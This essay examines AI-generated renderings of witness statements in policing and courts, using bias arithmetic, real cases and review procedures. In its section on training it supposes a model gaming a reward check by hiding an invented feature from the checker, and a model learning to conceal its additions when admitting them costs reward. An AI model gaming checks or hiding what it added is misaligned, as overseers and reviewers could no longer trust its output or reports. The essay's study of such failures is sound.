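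Charman, Gregory and Carlucci found in 2009 that believing a suspect is guilty can make people think he looks more like a facial composite. Likeness is a matter of degree, so a viewer can concentrate on the features that match and attribute the differences to the limits of the composite.

The bias makes a resemblance weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that reviewers who know nothing about the case see a good likeness in 40% of guilty suspects and 20% of innocent ones. If the other evidence makes guilt and innocence equally likely, a finding of good likeness raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 67%.

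Now suppose that a detective who believes in the suspect's guilt sees a good likeness in 70% of guilty suspects and 60% of innocent ones. The same finding should raise the probability only to 54%:

$$\frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.60} \approx 0.54$$

If she still gives her judgement of the likeness the weight that an uninformed reviewer's deserves, she will arrive at 67%. Part of the likeness she sees comes from the evidence that made her suspect him, so she is counting that evidence twice. If an informant's wrong tip led her to the man, it will also have made the picture look more like him to her, and the tip and the mistaken likeness will seem to confirm each other.

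An AI rendering gives this bias more to work with than the statement does. The witness described five things about the robber, and the model added seven more. Suppose that the suspect happens to match all seven, and that the detective lets each match raise the odds of guilt by a modest 30%. Together they multiply the odds by more than six:

$$1.3^7 \approx 6.3$$

None of that increase is justified, because a model given only the statement would have drawn the same nose whoever the robber was. A detective who instead compares the suspect with the statement can't make this mistake, because the statement doesn't describe a nose. She might still interpret "heavy" loosely if the suspect is of average build.

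A reviewer who knows the case theory could also misjudge how faithfully a picture follows the witness's statement. If she knows that the suspect has a scar on his left cheek, a sharp scar in the picture may look to her like a fair reading of "perhaps a scar". A colleague who hadn't heard about the suspect would be more likely to notice that the model had dropped the "perhaps". No experiment appears to have tested this kind of check, but it requires the same sort of judgement as the comparison with a composite, and a statement is just as open to interpretation.

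The reviewer should therefore compare the suspect with the picture before learning about the other evidence, or leave the comparison to someone who never learns about it. Even a careful comparison is weaker evidence if the police found the suspect because he resembled the picture, since he would then resemble it whether or not he was guilty.

### Spotting AI faces and labelling them

Most people now have trouble telling AI faces from photographs, and they don't realise it. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026), published by the University of New South Wales, describes an experiment its researchers ran with colleagues at the Australian National University. They removed pictures with obvious flaws, then asked 125 people whether each remaining face was real or AI-generated. The 89 people with ordinary face-recognition skills did only slightly better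 than chance. The other 36, *super-recognisers* who are exceptionally good at recognising real faces, did only a little better than the first group. People were confident in their ability even when their results didn't justify it.

The researchers think that people still look for the distorted teeth and badly attached ears of earlier AI pictures. The best generated faces don't have these flaws. If they stand out at all, it is because they are unusually symmetrical and average. Some ordinary participants did better than some super-recognisers, so an agency couldn't rely on its best face-recognisers alone to spot generated faces.

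Difficulty in spotting AI faces is a serious problem when somebody passes one off as a photograph. In the robbery, the police openly label the picture as AI-generated, so a reviewer gains nothing from being able to spot that herself. She needs to know whether the robber's nose looked like the one in the picture, and she can't work that out from the fact that the picture was generated.

Technical ways to establish a picture's origin have the same limit. *AI-generated media and the erosion of trust in legal settings*, a 2025 review, considers watermarks and authenticity protocols as partial remedies for fabricated evidence. A watermark could prove that the police's picture came from a particular model and that nobody altered it, but the statement it depicts might still be mistaken.

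A label removes the false belief that a camera recorded the robber. It is less clear whether it also stops the picture from influencing people. Judges have long given jurors a similar warning that a picture only illustrates testimony and is not evidence that the testimony is true. Newman and Feigenson write in The Jury Expert that such instructions often fail to protect people from bias. They thought an explicit warning about the power of photographs might work better, but left that question to future research.

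Park and Lee (2020), in *Effects of Computer-Generated Visual Evidence on Mock Jurors’ Legal Judgments*, found that people could tell illustrative pictures from substantive evidence but still judged a defendant more liable when the case included visual evidence. This suggests that knowing what a picture is for doesn't cancel its effect. However, the brief published summary gives only one overall result for visual evidence, so the substantive kind may have produced most of the increase.

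The wording of a label probably matters too. Warnings to witnesses work much better when they name the doubtful detail, and the same may be true of labels for reviewers. No published experiment seems to have compared a plain "AI-generated" label with one that lists the features the model invented, or tested any label on a rendering of a witness's statement.

Researchers also appear not to have directly tested whether a photorealistic face persuades reviewers more than a pencil sketch based on the same statement. The murder trial experiment compared an animation with still pictures, but movement isn't the same as realism. The headline experiment measured realism, but its viewers didn't know which pictures were fake.

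A sketch contains added details too, but its rough lines may remind viewers that the likeness is approximate. A photorealistic face could lead people to trust it too much or to expect too close a match. A neighbour who knows the robber might then rule him out because his nose doesn't match the picture. A test that measured only how strongly viewers believed the witness would miss this kind of mistake.

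## Recorded cases: police appeals, online investigations, asylum interviews and testimony archives

Police, internet users, government officials and human rights groups have used AI or reconstructed images to depict real events. People found most of the known errors by comparing the output with an original photograph, recording or transcript. In Goodyear, where the police had only witnesses' descriptions, nobody yet knows how accurate the pictures were.

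### Goodyear's photorealistic suspects

Mike Bonasera, an officer who has drawn suspects for the Goodyear police for about five years, interviews the witness, sketches the face in pencil and then gives the sketch to ChatGPT to generate a new image. By December 2025 he had used the method in two cases. The first, in April, was an attempted kidnapping in which a man grabbed a 14-year-old girl by the arm near an elementary school, according to Forensic Magazine's *Police Use AI to Generate Image of Suspect Based off Witness Statements*. The second, in November, involved a man who had fired a gunshot.

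The idea grew out of a social media trend, according to KJZZ's *Goodyear is one of the first police departments to use AI* (2025). Bonasera put one of his own drawings into ChatGPT and was astonished by the result. He then tried old sketches of people the police had since identified and thought the AI portraits closely resembled those people, according to Gizmodo's *Arizona Cops Are Now Using AI-Generated ‘Mugshots’ to Sketch Crime Suspects*. The police chief and the county attorney's office approved the method for open cases.

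Those trials had something close to ground truth, but they were easy to pass. They used sketches from solved cases, which are probably better than average because a good sketch can lead to an arrest. Bonasera also judged the likenesses himself, in cases he had worked on. A known-face test would be stricter. If people could name the person equally often from the pencil sketches and from ChatGPT's versions, ChatGPT would have made the faces more realistic without making them better likenesses.

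The department used AI mainly to get the public's attention. Bonasera told The Washington Post that most people now ignore a pencil drawing, and that the April picture brought a "deluge of tips", according to *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* (2025). In Police1's *Ariz. PD uses AI to enhance suspect sketches*, he calls the response overwhelming for the detectives. The department does not appear to have published the number of tips, or how many were worth following up.

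More tips are useful only if enough of them are right. Suppose a pencil sketch would bring 20 tips, one naming the right man, and an AI picture would bring 200, two naming him. With the AI picture, detectives would have to check 100 tips for each correct one instead of 20, and the second correct name would add little if the first was enough to find him. The AI picture would be much more valuable if the sketch would have brought no correct name. Two appeals with no arrests can't show which situation is more common.

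The process now takes minutes instead of hours, but accounts differ on how much the AI changes. A police spokesperson told Phoenix New Times that it "just sharpens the final product" (*Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts have doubts*). Bonasera, however, told a television reporter that he asks for older or younger faces, less blue eyes or a wider chin until the witness says "that's the guy" (Clark, *Goodyear PD uses AI for suspect sketches*).

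A witness who corrects the picture in this way is its main reviewer as well as its source. Bonasera thinks the detailed images also help witnesses clarify what they remember. But adults' ratings of their own EFIT-V composites only moderately predicted how good the likeness was, and a witness who says "that's the guy" after several rounds of changes may only be responding to a picture that has become familiar.

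Phoenix New Times also noticed that the department's first AI suspect, a white man with a thick brown moustache, looked strikingly like an AI action figure of Bonasera. The department had posted that figure, along with others of its officers, the day before it released the suspect's image. The resemblance may be a coincidence, or ChatGPT may draw many men with brown moustaches similarly. Comparing the suspect's image with the pencil sketch would show which shared features came from the sketch.

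Critics worry most about how certain the pictures look. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, said a rough sketch may be the best anyone can get from a memory of a stranger, and that its roughness makes this obvious. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union said people would notice if a picture was far off, but not if it had "six subtle differences" that together changed the face. Bonasera acknowledged that a realistic picture might make the police seem surer than they are. Both pictures carried a notice that they were AI-generated and did not depict a real person, but the notice didn't identify the features the witness had described.

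Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, raised a different objection. He told The Washington Post that a court can judge how far to trust a drawing because everyone knows how drawing works, but "no one knows how the AI works." Courts may be worse at judging drawings than he suggests, since people who knew the target named only 9% of the sketches in the 2005 comparison of composite systems. But a lawyer can at least ask an artist why he drew a particular nose. ChatGPT can also give a reason, but nobody could rely on it to explain how it produced the nose.

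The police describe the images as a way to get leads, not as grounds for an arrest. Garrett also finds them less worrying than faces generated from DNA, because they at least start from someone's visual memory. Both cases were still open in December 2025, and no one had been arrested.

### When the AI starts from a photograph

Police have also used AI on photographs of suspects. In September 2026 the sheriff of Martin County, North Carolina, took down an AI-altered image from an appeal about a break-in at a motor speedway. He then announced that his office would stop using AI to enhance suspects' photographs, as Weston (2026) reports in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*. His decision avoids an unnecessary risk, because the police already had a photograph to publish, and a blurry photograph at least shows viewers how little the camera recorded.

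An altered photograph caused wider confusion after the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university in September 2025. The FBI published six security-camera images of a person of interest. Only one showed the face from the front, and the person was wearing a cap and sunglasses. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, then posted what it called a "much clearer image of the suspect" on Facebook. DW's *Fact check* (2025) compared this image with the FBI's picture and established that it was an AI version of it.

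The AI had given the man a watch that wasn't in the original, replaced the symbol on his cap with gibberish, distorted the flag on his T-shirt, smoothed his skin and added a person in black trousers behind him. Anyone with the FBI's picture could find these errors, but they couldn't use it to check the face, because the camera hadn't recorded it clearly enough.

After an arrest, the police published a photograph of the suspect. Some internet users noticed that his ears, mouth and facial structure differed from those in the AI picture and concluded that the FBI had caught the wrong man. Cooper and Farid describe the AI picture's facial features as almost entirely hallucinated, so the differences provided no evidence about whether he was the person on camera.

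An AI picture led people to accuse the wrong man after a shooting in Minneapolis. On 7 January 2026 an agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, shot and killed Renee Good. Eyewitnesses filmed the agent, but a mask hid part of his face. Users of X asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" him, and the face it invented spread within hours, as NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) describes.

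Cooper and Farid, who ran their unmasking experiment in response to this and similar incidents, report that a reverse image search with the invented face led people to name the agent as Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. PolitiFact found another Steven Grove, a gun shop owner in Missouri who resembled the AI picture and said he had never been to Minnesota. Someone who had already seen the name online might have taken a Steven Grove with a similar face as strong confirmation.

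But a resemblance to an invented face is easy to find in a large population. If only one man in 100,000 looked enough like the picture to convince a stranger, about 1,300 of the roughly 130 million adult men in the United States would match. If the AI had made up the lower half of the face, the real agent might not be one of them.

Several news outlets, including the Star Tribune, identified the agent as Jonathan Ross. According to PolitiFact, the vice president and the homeland security secretary had both said that a car had dragged the agent the previous June, and the details matched a court filing that named Ross. The statements and the filing were useful because they didn't depend on the AI picture.

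Images are easier to check when people know the object shown. In September 2026 police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted a picture of a stolen bass guitar they had recovered and described it as a Fender worth NZ$4,299. The guitar in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. Commenters pointed out that a Squier was worth a fraction of that, according to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written article that draws on reporting by the broadcaster RNZ.

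A staff member had used AI to make the blurry photograph look sharper, and the AI had drawn the wrong logo. The manager of the music shop that owned the guitar confirmed that it was a Fender. The police admitted using AI and took the post down. Viewers could catch the mistake because the logo contradicted the caption and they knew what both brands looked like. The police also had the guitar, which they had traced by its serial number.

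A similar mistake in Westbrook, Maine, took longer to resolve. In 2025 an officer asked ChatGPT only to add a police badge to a photograph of seized drugs, but it also rewrote the lettering on the packages and changed some of the objects, according to The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025). When viewers pointed out that the lettering was gibberish, the police first insisted that the packaging really looked like that, according to Latin Times' *Maine Police Insist AI Photo of Drugs Seized in Bust*. They later published the original beside the altered version. The Miami Herald reports that a police captain told a local broadcaster the department had no good explanation for some of the changes.

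The Westbrook police had the original photograph and still defended the altered one, so having an original helps only if reviewers look at it. Wrong lettering on a package can be obvious nonsense. A mistake in a generated face would probably be harder to notice, because a nose can be wrong and still look realistic.

### Composites in wrongful convictions

Police can learn long after a conviction that they were looking for the wrong man. In 1984, police in Maryland arrested Kirk Bloodsworth for the murder of a young girl, largely because he resembled a composite. He received two life terms and spent nine years in prison, as Tredoux and colleagues recount, before DNA evidence cleared him in 1993. A later DNA match pointed to another man, who pleaded guilty.

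The DNA evidence identified the killer, but it did not show how much the composite contributed to the mistake. The composite could have been a poor likeness of the killer that happened to resemble Bloodsworth, or a reasonable likeness of both men. After Bloodsworth's arrest, the case against him also depended on how the police and witnesses interpreted other evidence.

The Innocence Project, which works to overturn wrongful convictions in the United States, reported in 2018 that witnesses had identified the wrong person in 69% of 367 cases. Of those cases, 27% involved a composite sketch. That comes to about 68 cases:

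$$367 \times 0.69 \times 0.27 \approx 68$$

Composites were therefore part of nearly a fifth of all the cases. Neither this share nor the 27% measures how often composites lead to wrongful convictions. To calculate that rate, researchers would also need to know how many composites the police made, including those that helped to catch the right person and those that produced no leads.

That number could be very large. Tredoux and colleagues cite a 2005 study reporting that a police service in one city of 3.5 million people made over 500 composites. The 68 known wrongful convictions would be about 0.7% of 10,000 investigations with composites, or about 0.014% of 500,000. Neither figure includes wrongful convictions that nobody has discovered.

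Some mistakes are much more likely to come to light than others. DNA can clear someone only if the culprit left biological evidence, the authorities kept it and somebody tested it. A robber who grabs a bag and runs may leave none. An innocent man convicted of that robbery because he resembled the AI picture would probably never appear in the Innocence Project's figures. The figures also wouldn't include a man the police questioned for a week and released, or a guilty man they overlooked because the picture was wrong.

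The 27% also needs a comparison group. Suppose that police had made composites in 27% of similar cases where witnesses identified the right person. Composites would then be equally common among correct and mistaken identifications, and the Innocence Project's figure would provide no sign that they caused mistakes. If the police had made composites in only 5% of the correct cases, the odds ratio would be about 7:

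$$\frac{0.27/0.73}{0.05/0.95} \approx 7$$

Even that wouldn't prove that composites caused the mistakes. Police usually make a composite when they have no suspect and the culprit was a stranger, and witnesses are also more likely to be wrong in those cases. Researchers would have to compare equally difficult cases. Exonerations can still show that a composite may contribute to a serious injustice, and they can suggest which mistakes researchers should look for in experiments.

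### Asylum summaries and AI-drafted police reports

Written accounts are easier to check than pictures in one respect, because a reviewer can compare them with the source sentence by sentence. The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, tested an AI tool that summarises transcripts of applicants' interviews. Its 2025 *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* reported that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked some references to the transcript. The researchers removed these summaries from the trial.

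The tool saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case, but fewer than half of the users who tested it said it gave them the correct information. The 9% figure combines missing references, which make true sentences harder to check, with inaccurate sentences, which may mislead caseworkers who don't check them. Because the faulty summaries were removed, the trial doesn't show how many of them caseworkers would have caught in normal use.

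A caseworker who reads the whole transcript to check the summary will lose much of the time the tool was meant to save. If 9% of summaries were faulty in normal use, 1,000 interviews would produce about 90 faulty summaries. A department could estimate the rate of each kind of error, without knowing what had happened to any of the applicants, by having people check a random sample of summaries against the transcripts.

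Suppose an applicant says that "three or maybe four" soldiers came to her house, and the summary gives the number as four. A reviewer can see from the transcript that the summary dropped her uncertainty. If she told another official that there were three, the summary also makes her account look inconsistent. Correcting it restores what she said, but the caseworker still can't tell from it how many soldiers came, or whether any did.

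The transcript can also contain mistakes. Many applicants speak through an interpreter, so an English transcript may record the interpreter's choice of words instead of the applicant's. A summary can match that transcript perfectly and still misrepresent the applicant. If officials don't show her the summary, she can't correct it. Her corrections would only add to her own account, but they might resolve an apparent contradiction.

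Police sometimes have a recording of the events they report. Software such as Axon's Draft One uses the audio from an officer's body camera to draft a report, which the officer then has to check. Wessler told Phoenix New Times that the software was "almost certain to introduce errors". Police in Heber City, Utah, tested AI report-writing software in late 2025. According to the television station FOX 13, it produced a report stating that an officer had turned into a frog, because the camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background.

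Readers can tell without watching the video that the officer didn't become a frog. A more dangerous mistake would be to attribute a threat from the film to the person the officer was questioning, because that would look normal in a police report. An officer who was in the room might notice the mistake, but a prosecutor reading the report later would have to listen to the recording to catch it.

A federal case in Chicago involved much less source material. In a November 2025 opinion about immigration agents' use of force, Judge Sara Ellis described body-camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report from a brief sentence of description and several images. Ellis had found discrepancies between agents' reports and the footage, and wrote in a footnote that the use of ChatGPT might explain the reports' inaccuracy.

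She could find the discrepancies because there was footage, but the footage didn't show whether ChatGPT had introduced them, since an agent can also write a false report without AI. One sentence and several images contain far too little information for a full account of a confrontation. To find out what ChatGPT had added, a reviewer would need the agent's sentence, the images and the first draft.

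### Renderings made with witnesses

Some projects give witnesses a much larger role in making the rendering. In 2016 Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, worked with Amnesty International to reconstruct Saydnaya, a Syrian military prison that independent monitors couldn't visit. They interviewed five former prisoners in Istanbul. As each man described the prison, a designer built a digital model of it so that the man could see a wall or door and ask for changes. They didn't use generative AI.

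The prisoners had seen little of the building because guards had often blindfolded them or kept them in the dark, so they knew parts of it mainly by sound. The artist Lawrence Abu Hamdan played them sounds with different echoes and asked which were closest to what they had heard, then used their answers to estimate the size of the spaces. Satellite pictures provided the building's outline, so the model combined several people's memories with a record that didn't depend on those memories.

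This method is sound for a place nobody can enter, but it carries some of the risks found in composite research. Once a designer has put a door in the model, a former prisoner may come to remember it there. If the team uses a corridor modelled from one man's account when interviewing the next, the second man's agreement will be weaker evidence. Amnesty was also campaigning against the abuses at the prison, which gave sceptics a reason to ask who had chosen the details. Eyal Weizman, the founder of Forensic Architecture, argues that distortions in survivors' accounts can themselves be evidence of what they went through. He may be right, but a reviewer would need other evidence to tell such a distortion from an ordinary mistake.

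The prison opened when the Syrian government fell in December 2024, so researchers can now measure its rooms and corridors. A room-by-room comparison could show which kinds of details were accurate in the survivors' accounts and the model, and whether the estimates based on echoes were accurate. It would be a rare test of a reconstruction from traumatic memories against the actual building. If a corridor in the model matched the real one, that would be some evidence that the witness had been in the building, but it wouldn't prove that a particular beating took place there.

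*Exhibit A-i*, which the Australian law firm Maurice Blackburn published in 2023, used AI image generators for a similar purpose. It depicted the experiences of refugees whom Australia had held in detention centres on Nauru and Manus Island, where journalists had little access. The project drew on statements from 32 people. The refugees worked with the image makers to adjust the pictures, so they could reject a scene that looked wrong.

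The refugees could do this best for things they remembered clearly, such as the layout of a tent or where a guard was standing. An image generator also had to fill in the folds in the canvas, the faces in the background and the light, and a refugee might have accepted these without remembering them. An approved picture is therefore good evidence that the witness considered it a fair depiction, but not that every detail in it was present. The statement remains the better source for anyone investigating what happened.

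AI pictures of abuse can also make real evidence easier to dismiss. Photojournalists raised this objection in 2023, when Amnesty International's Norwegian branch used AI images to publicise police violence during protests in Colombia, and Amnesty withdrew the images. Real photographs of those protests existed, so the AI versions added little, and the authorities could call them fake. The case for *Exhibit A-i* is stronger where no photograph exists, but a government that disputes the refugees' accounts could still point to the invented details.

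Domestic Data Streamers, a design studio in Barcelona, makes pictures for people who want to see a memory again. In its *Synthetic Memories* project, an interviewer asks about a scene from someone's past while a colleague turns the answers into prompts for an image model. The person looks at the results and asks for changes. According to an article by Will Douglas Heaven in MIT Technology Review (2024), one woman remembered standing on a neighbour's balcony as a child in the 1940s to look for her father in the prison below, a scene of which no photograph existed.

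The studio often prefers older image models because their blurry pictures feel more like memories. This is close to Hutchinson and colleagues' suggestion of leaving unstated details vague. A blurred face contains fewer invented features, and the woman is less likely to mistake the picture for a photograph. But even a blurry picture has to show the balcony and the prison in specific positions.

Pau Garcia, the studio's founder, says people react visibly when a picture matches their memory. That reaction is a reasonable test for this project, which aims to show how somebody remembers a moment. But the reaction can't show whether the memory is accurate, or how much of it came from earlier versions of the picture. A mistake about a balcony's railings may matter little to a woman who wants to remember her father.

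## Review procedures and court rules, judged by the evidence

A reviewer can find out which parts of the robbery picture came from the witness, even though she can't compare it with the robber, and the police can keep the picture away from other witnesses. Courts and legislatures have begun to write rules about AI and testimony, mostly for written statements and police reports. Most of these rules do more to help people judge a statement than to protect the memory of the person who gives it.

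### Recording the statement first

A reviewer comparing a picture with a witness's account needs a copy of the account from before the picture was made. In three English cases from 2026, much depended on whether the court had such a record.

In *R v FGD*, a rape trial, the complainant's phone held an AI-written summary of the complainant's memories, with likely cross-examination questions and suggested answers. According to Slaughter and May's *AI as witness coach*, the AI tool had said the exercise would show how "strong and consistent" the account was. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) reports that the trial judge halted the case, but the Court of Appeal ordered the trial to go ahead. The complainant had given their main evidence in a recorded interview soon after going to the police, long before using AI. The jury would therefore have to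 weigh only the later cross-examination answers against the AI material, all of which the lawyers could show them.

Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, describe a police officer who gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible, to get the offender the highest sentence. The sentencing judge relied only on the parts saying that the offender had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her, both of which she had said in the interview. The Court of Appeal called the officer's use of AI deplorable but found that the statement had not increased the sentence.

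In *Godwin v Godwin*, the defendant and his former wife said that they had written their own first drafts and that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *The dangers of using AI to assist with witness statements*. The High Court did not have those drafts and couldn't be sure that the statements were in the witnesses' own words, so it treated their evidence with caution, as Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* explains. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026) advises Australian lawyers to keep the first draft in case they need to prove that nothing false entered the statement during editing.

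An early record lets a reviewer detect later changes. It doesn't reveal what the witness misperceived, or what someone suggested to her before or during the interview, so the police should record the interviewer's questions as well as her answers. They should also keep the audio. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, reports a warning that social workers' use of AI transcription tools was harming the integrity of written documents. If a transcript turns "a dark beanie" into "a dark beard", a reviewer who has only the transcript will approve a picture of a bearded man.

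It is less certain whether an early statement also protects the witness's memory, because experiments on describing a face or recalling an event first have had mixed results.

### Marking each detail

A reviewer who has the witness's statement can list what the picture shows and mark each detail as stated, implied, contradicted or added. A detail is implied if the witness's words couldn't be true without it. If she said the robber was heavy, full cheeks suit the description but are an added detail, because a heavy man may have a thin face. If she also said she saw his moustache, her statement implies that his upper lip was uncovered, because she couldn't have seen a moustache through a mask.

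Suppose that the model made the beanie light grey. Part of the check would look like this:

| Detail in the picture | What the witness said | Mark | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick moustache | He had a thick moustache | Stated | Keep it |
| Uncovered upper lip | She saw his moustache | Implied | Keep it |
| Light grey beanie | He wore a dark beanie | Contradicted | Correct it |
| Sharp scar on the left cheek | He perhaps had a scar there | Scar stated, certainty added | Show versions with and without it |
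| Full cheeks | He had a heavy build | Added | Blur them or list them in a warning |
| Broad nose | Nothing | Added | Blur it or list it in a warning |
| Brown eyes | Nothing | Added | Blur them or list them in a warning |

This check catches the grey beanie and the missing "perhaps", but not the witness's own mistakes, so the moustache counts as stated even if she saw the edge of a scarf. The check also can't establish whether the nose is right, but it shows the police which features to name in a warning. Nobody seems to have measured how accurately reviewers can mark up an AI rendering.

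In a written narrative, the reviewer must also check the links between events. If the witness said only that the robber ran and that a car then started, writing "he ran to a waiting car" adds a connection she didn't make.

Two people who mark the same narrative separately can estimate how many faults both of them missed. Suppose one finds eight unsupported details and the other finds six, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's eight, so her six are probably about half of the total:

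$$\frac{8 \times 6}{4} = 12$$

Together they found ten faults, which leaves about two unfound. The true number is probably higher, because this method assumes that all faults are equally easy to notice, and some will be so subtle that most readers miss them.

### Showing the spread or leaving gaps

A reviewer can also ask the model for many pictures based on the same statement. If some show broad noses and others show narrow ones, the witness's words didn't determine the nose. This takes little effort and can reveal additions that the reviewer overlooked because they seemed natural.

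It misses features that the model nearly always draws the same way. If a model gives heavy men in their forties brown eyes 95% of the time, the chance that all of 20 pictures will have brown eyes is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

So in about a third of such sets, every picture will show the same eye colour, although the witness never mentioned it. A reviewer who mistakes that agreement for confirmation would be better off seeing only one picture.

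The set of pictures suits a detective better than the witness, who would see a different invented nose in each one. It could also cause trouble in a public appeal, since strangers in the experiment by Bruce and colleagues made more wrong picks when shown four composites than when shown a single blend.

Blurring the features that the witness didn't describe removes the added details instead of revealing them. It might also protect her memory, since she would see no particular nose to remember. However, it would also hide most of the inner face, which people who know the robber rely on to recognise him. The remaining beanie, moustache and heavy build could belong to thousands of men. The unblurred picture doesn't really narrow this down, because its nose is a guess, but it may prompt more people to call the police. No experiment appears to have compared how often people correctly name blurred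 and completed AI faces.

Gaps are much easier to justify in writing. A writer can state that the witness did not describe the robber's eyes or see which way he ran, without any loss to the reader.

### A second reviewer and a second witness

A second reviewer who has only the statement and the picture can't be biased by what the police know about a suspect. The evidence for using one is indirect, because Charman and colleagues studied comparisons between a suspect and a composite, not checks against a statement. The second reviewer could also misread the witness the same way the first did. For example, both might take "heavy" to mean fat when the witness meant muscular, and only she could correct them.

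Another person who saw the robbery can add information about the robber himself. In the earlier example, a second independent witness raised the probability of a moustache from 80% to 94%.

Much of that gain disappears if the second witness has seen the picture. Suppose that half the time she repeats what it shows instead of relying on her own memory. If half of all possible robbers have a moustache, the probability that this one did, given that both witnesses report it, is

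$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.86$$

The second witness has a 0.9 chance of agreeing with the first if the first is correct, and a 0.6 chance if the first is mistaken. Her agreement would add very little evidence, but the detective would think he had two witnesses.

He should also compare the two statements rather than pictures made from them. If both witnesses describe a heavy man in his forties with a moustache, the same model may give him the same nose in both pictures, although neither witness described his nose.

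### Keeping the picture from other witnesses

Direct experiments support keeping a picture from other witnesses until they have seen a lineup. In most of them, seeing a misleading composite made witnesses more likely to pick someone who resembled it. The experiments used older composites, so the size of the risk from an AI-generated face is unknown.

This precaution doesn't help the witness who helped make the picture. It also conflicts with the picture's purpose, since the police can't control who sees a public appeal. If they already have a suspect, they can hold the lineup before publishing the picture. If they don't, they can at least find the other witnesses and record their statements before publishing it, then ask each one before any later lineup whether they have seen it.

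### Calibration on known faces

A police force could carry out all these checks and still not know how often its pictures resemble the right people. It could estimate this by *calibrating* its method with a known-face test in which mock witnesses wait as long as real witnesses do and work with the same officers and software.

Suppose that people who know the faces correctly name 30 of 200 pictures, or 15%. The usual 95% interval is

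$$0.15 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.15 \pm 0.05$$

The data are therefore consistent with a true rate of roughly 10% to 20%. But this assumes that the 200 results are independent. If the pictures show only ten different people, 20 pictures of each, one very distinctive man could account for many of the successes. With a correlation of 0.1 between results for the same person, the number of independent results would be about

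$$\frac{200}{1 + 19 \times 0.1} \approx 69$$

and the interval would widen to roughly 7% to 23%. Researchers would therefore learn more from 200 different faces than from 20 attempts at each of ten.

The 15% success rate applies to real cases only if they resemble the test. Suppose half of the mock witnesses made their picture on the same day and 25% succeeded, while the other half waited a week and 5% succeeded. A police force whose witnesses wait a week nine times out of ten should expect 7%, not 15%. Researchers can adjust for delay or a poor view in this way if the test varied them, but to adjust for the fear of a real robbery they would need to know how much it affects accuracy. A force that uses a commercial model would also have to repeat the test when the company changes the model.

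The same test could cover individual details. Researchers could count how often mock witnesses are right when they say "perhaps", and how often the model's invented noses are close to the real ones. If "perhaps a scar" were right half the time, a detective would have a reason to show the face both with and without the scar, though she still wouldn't know which version was right in her case.

### Turning the checks into training

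A developer could use the same known faces to train the model, with a reward based on the real face. The model could then learn which noses are most common among men whom witnesses call heavy, but it still could not learn what one particular robber's nose looks like.

The choice of reward affects what a reviewer can learn from the spread of pictures. Suppose that 70% of men who fit a statement have brown eyes. If the developer rewards the right eye colour, a model that always draws brown eyes will be right 70% of the time. A model that draws them in 70% of its pictures, matching the population, will be right only 58% of the time:

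$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

Training for accuracy would favour a model that gives the man the same eye colour in every picture, so variation between pictures would no longer reveal that the witness hadn't mentioned it. To avoid this, the developer could generate many pictures from each statement and reward the logarithm of the share that show the right colour. If 70% of the men whose eyes go unmentioned have brown eyes, the model gets the highest average reward when 70% of its pictures show brown eyes.

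Another option is to penalise added detail directly. In the earlier example, a reward advantage of 0.41 led the trained model to draw vivid pictures about 98% of the time. If the vivid picture contains seven added details, the plain one contains none, and each added detail lowers the reward by 0.1, the advantage becomes a disadvantage of 0.29. The trained model would then draw vivid pictures only about 5% of the time.

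This works only if the program or person that counts the additions can see them. A model could earn a good score by shading half of the face so that viewers see a broken nose that the checker doesn't list. It could also leave out so much that the picture is no use in an appeal. The developer would need to test how people respond to the trained model's pictures rather than rely on the count.

A model could instead report what it added. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested a related method on language models in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After answering, the model writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. The developer rewards this account only for honesty, and an admission doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. The same separation would matter for renderings, because a model that lost points for admitting that it had invented a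 nose would learn not to mention it.

Training of this kind suits the robbery case well, because a rater doesn't need to have seen the robber to score the report. If the report attributes the broad nose to the witness, the rater can check her statement and mark the report false. An image generator may not be able to write such a report, so a language model would probably have to compare the finished picture with the statement. That model might overlook an addition just as a human reviewer would.

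Research on source attribution offers a more mechanical test. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to cite the sentences its answer depends on. It checks a citation by removing the cited text and measuring whether the model becomes less likely to give the same answer. Similarly, a reviewer could remove "heavy" from the robbery statement and generate the picture again from the same starting noise. If the nose became narrower, "heavy" had influenced it. But the nose would still be an added detail, because the witness never described it. If removing "thick moustache" left the moustache in place, the model would have drawn one on this robber anyway. No published study appears to have tried either method on renderings of witness statements.

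### Rules about a witness's own words

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, published its final report on AI and court documents in October 2026. It recommends that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts “should have to declare AI use”* (2026). The working group wants to protect the integrity of the evidence and make sure that witnesses give it in their own words. The group is concerned with how AI affects a statement, so the declaration would not ban any particular tool, according to Carolino's *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026).

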